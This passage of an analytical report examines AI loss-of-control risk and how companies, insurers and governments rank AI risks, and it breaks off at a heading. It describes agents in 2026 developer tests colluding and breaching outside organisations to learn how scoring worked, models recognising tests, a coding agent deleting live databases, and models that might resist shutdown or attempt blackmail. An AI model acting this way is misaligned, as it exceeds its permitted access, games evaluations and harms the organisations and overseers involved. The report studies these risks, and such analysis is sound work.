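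Even a model that passes every realistic test could still behave badly at a low rate. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, the conventional 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a year would cause about 3,000 incidents. A developer would need millions of trials to rule out behaviour that is rare but still frequent enough to matter at that scale.

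The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is now doubtful. Casper and Mindermann report that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaved as its developers intended.

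Testers therefore also study why unwanted behaviour arises, which helps them judge where it might appear next. Sometimes developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. Other times, a system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Bengio and colleagues add that a system without either flaw could still undermine control if a person deliberately directed it to.

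### Measuring opportunity

Opportunity is the easiest of the three to assess, because much of it is documented. Bengio and colleagues look at how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has many more ways to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does.

Stix and colleagues recommend starting with opportunity because the science of capability and propensity is immature. They advise organisations to ask whether an AI system needs each connection for its task, list everything the connection would allow it to do, and grant only the permissions the task requires. This is sensible, but a list of permissions covers only the access that people meant to give. A capable system may find other access, so an assessor can't treat opportunity as independent of capability.

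*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own work, describes how society could enter a "state of vulnerability" as AI systems gain ability and access. In that state, at least one system would have, or could acquire, enough of both for a single trigger to cause bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger might be a conflict between the system's goals and people's, or an ordinary malfunction. Apollo argues that a completely safe future is highly implausible, because no complex technology has ever been free of unknown failures and each change in the systems or their use brings another chance of failure.

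Whether these repeated risks lead to disaster depends on how the odds change over time. If the chance of losing control were 1% every year, the total risk would reach 39% over 50 years. If it started at 1% and safeguards halved it each year, the total would stay below 2% indefinitely. Apollo's argument is a good reason to expect continuing danger, but unless safeguards improve too slowly, it doesn't show that loss of control is likely in the end.

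### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests run by the agents' developers. In the largest known case, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then acted to contain them.

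METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

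Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Malicious code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), the Associated Press linked OpenAI's pause in training its latest models to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

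None of these incidents was a loss of control under the international report's definition, because the developers could still stop their agents, but some arguably were under the EU Code's definition. Stix and colleagues would presumably call them deviations unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion.

### Precursors or containment errors?

Before the July attack became public, Casper and Mindermann called behaviour that undermines control an early warning of loss of control. The attack fits that description because the agents worked together when they should have been isolated, they reached a real company, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after the victim disclosed it. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that such behaviour appeared in rudimentary forms in the laboratory, and that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

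Someone who sees only containment errors can argue that OpenAI had set its agents a hacking task and they attacked the wrong target, and that Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, which a company can correct. The agents also showed no sign that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down. The 700 attackers don't amount to 700 separate warnings, since one flaw could account for all of them if they ran on the same model and read the same messages.

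METR's finding about motive supports both sides. It is reassuring that the agents were trying to learn how a test is scored, which is very different from seeking power. But many loss of control scenarios require only a system that pursues a narrow goal and treats safeguards as obstacles, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. Agents that attack an outside company to understand a scoring system come fairly close to that. Calling the incidents malfunctions doesn't rule out the risk either, since Stix and colleagues count malfunctions among the possible triggers for loss of control.

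How far the incidents should change an estimate depends on how surprising they would be if AI were going to remain controllable. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of eventual loss of control at 10%, and thinks incidents like these would be 90% likely on the way there. If they would be only 30% likely otherwise, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

But any company that runs thousands of hacking tests will sometimes make a mistake. If she therefore thinks the incidents would be 80% likely even in a future where people keep control, her estimate should rise only to 11%. Measuring how often agents cross boundaries in properly configured tests, and in work unrelated to hacking, would provide better evidence.

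On present evidence, the incidents are a strong reason to raise estimates of how often containment and detection fail, but a weaker reason to raise estimates of how often people then try and fail to regain control. Anyone who estimates the overall risk by multiplying the probabilities of these steps should therefore raise the first two more than the last.

### A bowtie for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, uses a bowtie to estimate the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats that could cause this, each with two or three barriers. The probability that a threat leads to loss of control is the chance that it arises multiplied by the chance that all its barriers fail, and the total is the sum of these six probabilities. A Monte Carlo simulation of 1,000 runs, with input ranges based on the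 literature, gave a median total of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The table gives the preprint's most likely input values. Deceptive alignment means that a system behaves well only until it can safely stop doing so, and corrigibility means that it lets people correct it. The last two columns are recalculations. The first multiplies the failure rates, as the preprint does, and the second assumes that whenever the strongest barrier fails, the rest fail too.

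| Threat | Chance it arises | Barriers and how often each fails | Path if failures are independent | Path if they coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that rapidly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Audits 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
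| Loss of corrigibility | 12% | Oversight procedures 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Disabled off switches | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, backup switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access controls 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | | | 12.4% | 37.7% |

A simpler case shows why the last two columns differ so much. Suppose a threat has a probability of 15% and faces three barriers that each fail half the time. If the barriers fail independently, the probability that the threat occurs and gets past all three is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.9%. If they always fail together, it is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%, because three barriers then protect no better than one. Real barriers are probably somewhere in between, so assuming independence probably understates the risk.

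Another assumption, that the six paths never overlap, pushes the total up. The preprint adds their probabilities, although a deceptive system might well disable its off switch too, and the appendix describes loss of corrigibility as a subset of alignment failures. If the paths were independent, the total would be 11.8% rather than 12.4%, and more overlap would lower it further. This correction is much smaller than the one for barriers that fail together, unless the paths overlap heavily.

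### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval is only three percentage points wide, even though the event has never happened and could be more than 40 years away, because the simulation draws each uncertain input separately. The left side of the bowtie has 23 of these inputs, six for the threats and 17 for the barriers. In each run, a high value for one is usually offset by a low value for another, so the errors largely cancel, just as the total of 23 dice is almost always close to its average.

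Errors in judgement about AI don't cancel out in this way, because an expert who is too optimistic about monitoring is probably too optimistic about containment. The same barriers also recur across threats, with alignment techniques and limits on computing power appearing three times each. The simulation draws a new value each time, so it doesn't account for a single misjudgement of alignment techniques affecting several threats. Setting all 23 inputs to the most favourable end of the preprint's ranges gives a total of about 4%, while the least favourable end gives about 30%.

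The preprint includes a milder version of this test, which varies only the six threat probabilities together. The result is 8.2% with all six at their lowest values and 17.9% with all six at their highest. Both figures are outside the supposed 90% interval.

The evidence for the inputs is often thin. According to the appendix, many of the ranges have no direct support in any source, and the preprint infers them from general remarks. The failure rate for containment rests partly on forum accounts of a role-playing game in which one person, acting as an AI, tries to talk another into releasing it. The agreement between the preprint's result and expert estimates, which the preprint presents as reassuring, is not an independent check, because the inputs come from the same body of expert opinion, including Carlsmith's estimate.

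The preprint also ranks groups of barriers by how much they affect the total, with alignment techniques first and access controls last. The order largely follows how many times each group appears in the diagram (three for alignment techniques, one for access controls), so an analyst who drew a different diagram could easily get another ranking.

### The severity score

The right side of the bowtie diagram has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, each with a severity between 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 if control is lost. It concludes that safeguards would keep the harm fairly low in most cases.

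The methods section implies something else. It multiplies the probability of losing control by the chance that the barriers against each consequence fail, then by the severity of that consequence, and adds up the six results. The 12.8% is therefore already in the score. The preprint's own values confirm this. Without the probability of losing control, the six terms are

1.8 + 1.9 + 1.8 + 3.5 + 2.3 + 2.8 ≈ 14.1

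and 14.1 × 0.128 ≈ 1.8, which is very close to the reported figure. So 1.85 is a score averaged over all futures, including the 87% in which people never lose control. The truly conditional score is about 14, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 10. It exceeds 10 because the six consequences can happen together, and the method adds their severities. Neither number supports the claim that losing control would usually be mild.

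The bowtie is more useful as a list of things to investigate. It identifies barriers whose failure rates researchers could start to measure, and the 2026 incidents provide some early data on containment and monitoring. Tegmark and colleagues recommend this kind of research, in which analysts try to estimate each promising control method's chance of success. Until that work is further along, the 12.8% is best treated as the result of one set of assumptions.

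### Why experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues report a range of expert opinion on the risk of losing control of AI but don't give a probability. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider such catastrophes implausible. Some of the sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, and others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

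Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, propensities and deployment. The 2026 incidents are better evidence on some of these than on others. They make it harder to rely on monitoring, at least as companies practised it that summer, but they don't show that AI systems will become able to resist every attempt to regain control. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever be able to do so can accept all of METR's findings and still consider the risk low.

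Tegmark and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of the international report, which found broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. The same edition found that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible in that period, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a modest possibility that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition, published before the summer's incidents, still judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind.

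It also found too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and propensities would grow into a real danger of losing control. Analysts lack detailed models of how that might happen, and nobody has established how capable an AI must be before safeguards should be compulsory. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless warn that managing the risk could require substantial preparation, which governments would have to begin while experts still disagree about whether it is needed.

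## Which AI risks do companies, insurers and governments put first?

Three surveys from 2026 show that business risk managers who rank AI among their biggest worries are thinking mostly of lawsuits, hackers and expensive projects that fail, and rarely of loss of control. Insurers share these worries and also fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Governments have more reason than companies or insurers to care about catastrophe, but they struggle to fit AI into their lists of risks.

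### Three surveys of risk professionals

AI ranked second in the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's corporate arm. This was its highest rank yet, up from tenth a year earlier. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports a similar survey, run in January by two North American societies of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveys risk managers every quarter. Help Net Security reported the third-quarter results in *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*.

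| Survey | Who answered | What the survey measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | 3,338 risk managers, executives, brokers and insurance experts in 97 countries and territories | How often respondents chose each risk, with up to three choices per industry | Second with 32%, behind cyber incidents with 42% |
| Gartner | 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives | A combined score for each emerging risk | Four of the top five risks involve AI |
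| Actuarial societies | About 350 risk professionals in insurance and finance, including over 100 senior leaders | The one risk likely to affect the respondent's own organisation most | 8% of senior leaders chose AI for 2026, and 27% for three or more years ahead |

The percentages show how often respondents chose a risk, so Allianz's 32% for AI doesn't measure how likely a loss is. A respondent who chose AI may expect frequent small losses or one enormous loss.

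In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* reported that insurers had confirmed few losses from AI, and that AI would not rank among the main causes of loss based on claims data alone. This is compatible with the survey respondents' answers, because they may expect losses that haven't happened yet. Insurers may also record some AI losses as fraud or cybercrime.

The actuaries' results vary by employer, but some of the groups are tiny. Among senior leaders at life insurers, the share who chose AI rose from 6% for 2026 to 19% for the longer term. These percentages fit a group of 16 people, so the rise is from one person to three. At consulting firms the share rose from 35% to 53%, probably from six people to nine. The overall rise from 8% to 27% is better evidence because it represents about 20 people.

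AI may also have risen partly because the list of options changed. The actuaries' top five for 2026 has AI where earlier lists had "disruptive technology". A survey of emerging risks also partly measures how new the risks are. Bean and Hall suggest that climate risks have fallen in the rankings because companies now routinely measure and manage them, not necessarily because they matter less.

### What respondents meant by AI risk

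The list Allianz's respondents chose from gave trouble introducing AI, legal liability and false information as examples of AI risk. According to Allianz Commercial, respondents' concerns were operational, legal and reputational. Operational risks include errors that spread through automated work. Legal risks include lawsuits over biased decisions and uncertainty about who has to pay when an AI system causes harm. Reputational risks include damage to a brand from fake videos. Among respondents, 44% thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, while 19% thought the opposite.

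Gartner's top five is more specific:

1. AI helps attackers find software flaws faster than companies can fix them.
2. War, sanctions or damaged infrastructure disrupt energy supplies.
3. A company bases big decisions on benefits from AI that arrive late, fall short or never come.
4. Competitors use AI better and take the company's customers.
5. Jobs change faster than employees can learn the new skills.

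Gartner's third entry, "AI strategy miscalculation", was new to the ranking. IT-Online reports that it covers investing too aggressively, choosing unsuitable uses and starting before the organisation is ready. The fourth entry, also new, is nearly the opposite risk, that a company that avoids overinvesting may fall behind its rivals. Neither would injure anyone, so a safety engineer following Guide 51 would not count either as a risk.

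The actuaries' survey had the broadest definition of AI risk, covering losses from the intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Loss of control would fit that definition, but it wasn't one of the 17 options. A respondent worried about it could have chosen the general AI option, which also covered problems such as a chatbot insulting customers. Someone who feared a pandemic started with the help of AI had at least three suitable options: AI, infectious diseases and biological weapons. Respondents could also write in a risk, but the few who did most often named "social inflation", the tendency of lawsuits to cost insurers more each year.

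These surveys are therefore not evidence that risk professionals consider loss of control unlikely. Allianz did not list it as a separate risk either, and the actuaries' survey asked about effects on the respondent's own organisation, which draws attention away from harm to others.

### How AI enters a risk register

A company can give AI a standalone entry in its risk register, add it to existing entries such as fraud and data protection, or do both. According to Help Net Security, 54% of the 225 senior risk and audit leaders Gartner surveyed in 2025 said their organisations did both. Another 23% had only a standalone entry, down from 36% the year before. The remaining 23% either included AI only in other entries or didn't record it.

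Both kinds of entry are useful. Suppose a bank uses one AI model to answer customers, assess loans and detect fraud. If AI has only a standalone entry, the entry's owner is probably someone in the technology department who knows little about loans. If AI appears only in the three departments' entries, each department can judge its own exposure, but nobody may notice that all three depend on the same model and could fail together.

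Loss of control fits badly in either place. No department of the bank could prevent it, and most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the bank.

### Why a careful company can rank catastrophe low

A company's owners can't normally lose more than the company is worth, however much harm it does. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

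Firm's expected loss = 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

Society's expected loss = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The same firm might also face a 20% chance of losing $50 million on a failed AI project, an expected loss of $10 million. On its risk register, the project would rank well above the trillion-dollar disaster. The risk manager's arithmetic is correct, but it includes only losses to the firm, not losses to the rest of society.

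The difference also affects how much the firm will spend on safety. A safeguard that costs $10 million and halves the chance of disaster would save society an expected $500 million, but it would save the firm only $500,000. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the firm, a disaster ten times worse would add nothing to the firm's loss.

Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Their managers may care about strangers, fear prosecution, or count public safety among the company's objectives. A bigger company also has more to lose. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. On paper, it could pay for $1 trillion of damage. But much of that value depends on expected future profits, which might vanish after such a disaster. Its cash and short-term investments were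 about $132 billion in June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Adding the $81 billion raised in the offering brings the total to $213 billion, about a fifth of the damage.

### How insurers are responding

Insurance could close some of this gap. An insurer that has to pay for the harm will charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them until they improve. But many insurers are preparing to cover less of the harm caused by AI.

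Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and another removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

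By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG, a large US insurer, told a regulator it had no plans to apply the exclusions it was requesting.

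Most AI cover is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes losses from AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. An old policy with broad wording may pay for an AI loss that the insurer did not anticipate, but the claim can also lead to a long dispute. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to go elsewhere. Marsh negotiates for the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions, but it is right that exclusions leave its clients with more of the risk.

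Insurers sell dedicated AI policies, but the amounts of cover are small. Munich Re, which mostly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. The head of Testudo, a firm that specialises in AI insurance, told the *Journal* that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells that much.

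Bloomberg Law notes that some insurance policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Since nobody can fully explain a frontier model, a strict reading of that exclusion could leave very little covered.

Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction and now often state that they cover AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a loss that their policies may still not cover. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted live databases and their backups in nine seconds. Cyber policies are generally written for losses caused by an intruder, but this agent had used valid credentials. Such losses become more likely as a company lets its agents do more on their own.

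### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers can cope with large losses if they don't all happen together. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was much more worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of companies at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the number will almost always be between 70 and 130, so an insurer with $500 million in reserve is safe. If instead every customer relies on the same AI model and all the claims come from one fault, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer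 will go bankrupt the first time the fault appears.

Insurers use accumulation scenarios to estimate what they would owe across all their policies if a single AI failure, such as a bad update to a popular model, affected many customers. They can limit their total losses from a hurricane by insuring houses in different regions. That works less well with AI, because a bakery in Ohio and a law firm in Paris may depend on the same model. Some insurers therefore exclude AI failures that affect many customers at once, which is sensible for the insurer but removes the cover that customers would need in the worst case.

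National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI insurance to cyber insurance, which began as silent cover (under policies that neither named nor excluded the risk), went through a period of exclusions and then became a separate market. AI insurance may well develop the same way for ordinary losses such as defamation or deleted files, since insurers will learn from claims how to price them, but they can't learn to price a global catastrophe this way.

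Even a modest policy may make a developer safer, because insurers often run simulations to see how often a model makes errors before they cover it, and they can require safeguards. But an insurer's possible loss is limited, as the developer's is. An insurer that covers up to $50 million pays the same whether an accident costs $50 million or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to investigate what could raise the damage above $50 million.

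### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States have to tell buyers what could hurt their investment. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to these "risk factors", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had earlier devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them.

Anthropic warns investors of risks ranging from the loss of key staff to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company links the catastrophic or existential risks to AI systems developed or operated without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. It also warns that models might resist being shut down or try something like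 blackmail to stay in operation, and that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic repeatedly describes such harms by their effect on the company. It warns, for example, that models developing too fast for adequate safety measures could lead to accidents, new regulation or damage to its reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". Prospectuses are written this way because the law governing them exists to protect investors. But Anthropic's does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it might harm.

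According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic wrote in a September draft that models may recognise its tests, which significantly limits its ability to judge whether the models are safe. Anthropic did not state in the draft how much it spends on safety, but it has separately reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July.

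People disagree about whether the warnings go too far or not far enough. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly list many risks. On that view, a frightening sentence among 93 pages shows little about what managers believe. thezvi complains, by contrast, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of AI behaviour as routine, and plays down the danger to look like a normal company. Both could be right, because a lawyer has good reason to include every risk even when the company has good reason not to dwell on the worst one.

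Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, but this doesn't show that investors thought the existential risk was small. As thezvi points out, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will do equally badly. Every other investment will do just as badly, so a rational investor can ignore extinction when choosing between them. A share price can reflect the risk of disasters that the market would survive, but only for losses up to the value of the company.

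### What governments put on their lists

National governments have to consider harm to their citizens, but the UK's National Risk Register does not score AI as it scores emergencies such as a pandemic or a cyber attack. For each emergency, officials describe a reasonable worst case and place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition left AI off the grid and listed it among the chronic risks, which are continuing problems that gradually weaken the economy or national security. Its examples of AI risks were a rise in disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

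In 2025 the British government moved these long-term problems into a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them, including AI. The separation makes sense for planners, who need to know how many hospital beds or generators a particular emergency would require. But it means the main register can include sudden disasters involving AI only under other headings. Officials would count an AI-assisted attack on the power grid as a cyber attack, much as a company adds AI to its entry for fraud. The register also covers at most the next five years, so it isn't suited to a danger that may be decades away.

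In the United States, a 2022 law required the government to assess threats that could set back civilisation worldwide. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the research organisation RAND wrote for the Department of Homeland Security, covers AI and five other threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. RAND judged that AI could make several of the others worse, and it included the possibility that people would lose power over their own future. This is much closer to what researchers who study loss of control worry about than anything in the three business surveys.

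RAND could use craters and layers of ash to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but no such record exists for AI. Listing AI alongside these hazards shows that the US government has reason to take it seriously, but doesn't establish whether the government should spend more on AI risks than on pandemics.

Governments may soon need better estimates of the losses AI could cause. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry want the US government to cover AI liabilities that are too large for insurers. If it agreed, it would have to estimate how much it might owe. Even without such a promise, the public would bear most of the loss from a trillion-dollar disaster if the company that caused it could pay only the first billion.

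## Which AI risks do AI experts rank highest, and how sound are the rankings?

In late 2025, a panel of 272 AI experts rated 24 AI risks by the harm they could do to anyone, whereas companies rank such risks mostly by what they could lose. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power ranked near the top of the panel's list. Two common ranking methods can put the same pair of risks in opposite orders, so it helps to know how such rankings work before relying on this one.

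### Scores and expected harm

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors put each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score sets its priority. In many versions the score is the likelihood level times the severity level. Here is an invented scale of that kind:

| Level | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Fewer than 10 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 999 |
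| 3 | 10% to 40% | 1,000 to 99,999 |
| 4 | 40% to 80% | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 5 | Above 80% | More than 1 million |

A 0.5% chance of 10 million deaths scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a 90% chance of 100 deaths scores 5 × 2 = 10. But the expected deaths are

0.005 × 10 million = 50,000

0.9 × 100 = 90

So the matrix gives the second risk twice the score of the first, although its expected death toll is more than 500 times lower. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion. It happens because the levels show only an order. Level 5 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad, and here it stands for 100,000 times as many deaths.

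A better scale would make each level of likelihood and severity ten times the one below it, and add the two levels instead of multiplying them. Ten million deaths is five levels above 100 deaths, and a 0.5% chance is about two levels below a 90% chance. A 0.5% chance of ten million deaths would therefore rank about three levels above a 90% chance of 100 deaths, which is about right because its expected death toll is more than 500 times as high.

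### Cox's critique

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identified four problems. First, matrices distinguish risks poorly. A typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps under 10%. On the scale above, a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths and a 0.9% chance of 2 billion deaths both score 5, although the expected deaths are 200 and 18 million. Second, matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Third, they are a poor guide to spending. Fourth, they depend on subjective inputs, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

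Cox's harshest phrase, "worse than useless", applies to risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a matrix that has only two levels, low and high, on each side. A risk that is high on one side and low on the other counts as medium, and a risk that is low on both counts as low. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. (These numbers are chosen for illustration.)

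- A risk with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65. The matrix rates it medium, and its true size is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065.
- A risk with severity 0.375 has frequency 0.375. The matrix rates it low, and its true size is 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.14.

With these numbers, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Anyone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, which is worse than choosing at random.

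Lists of AI risks probably have this pattern too, since they combine common, mostly limited harms, such as fraud, with rare harms that could be enormous. A matrix is therefore least trustworthy for comparing these two kinds of harm, which is the comparison people argue about most.

### Do matrices fail in practice?

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections transmissible by blood transfusion in Canada, using data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The risks that the matrix rated low differed in size by a factor of about 1,000, which supports Cox's complaint about resolution. But the real data contained no reversal between the low and medium categories. To produce one, the researchers had to fit a curve to the data and generate four artificial infections. The matrix rated two of these medium, although both posed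 a smaller risk than a real infection it rated low.

The same data show that ranking by expected harm also needs judgement. The researchers gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the Epstein-Barr virus, which most blood donors carried, a severity of 100. Multiplying severity by frequency gives an expected harm of 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein-Barr. If the researchers had judged HIV to be a million times as severe as Epstein-Barr, rather than a thousand times, HIV's expected harm would have been slightly higher than Epstein-Barr's.

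Defenders of risk matrices mostly value the discussion they prompt. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts many of Cox's points but thinks matrices keep a workshop on track and promote discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning matrices, provided that people use the results to inform a decision rather than to determine it. The value of discussion is a fair defence of a matrix that a team fills in together, but a weaker defence of a coloured chart in a published report, because the report's readers didn't hear the discussion.

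Neither method is enough to decide where to spend money. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk with 50,000 expected deaths, but $1 million would remove the risk with 90, the $1 million should go to removing the smaller risk.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, using the Delphi method with three anonymous rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw a summary of one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

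Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

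A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm comparable to global democratic collapse. The full scale covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied.

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

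| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

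"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and "false information" means errors that AI spreads inadvertently.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by September 2030. The top five are nearly tied, with mean severity varying by only 0.05 points and overlapping intervals for the chance of catastrophe. Those intervals describe only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same mistake.

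### Where misalignment came

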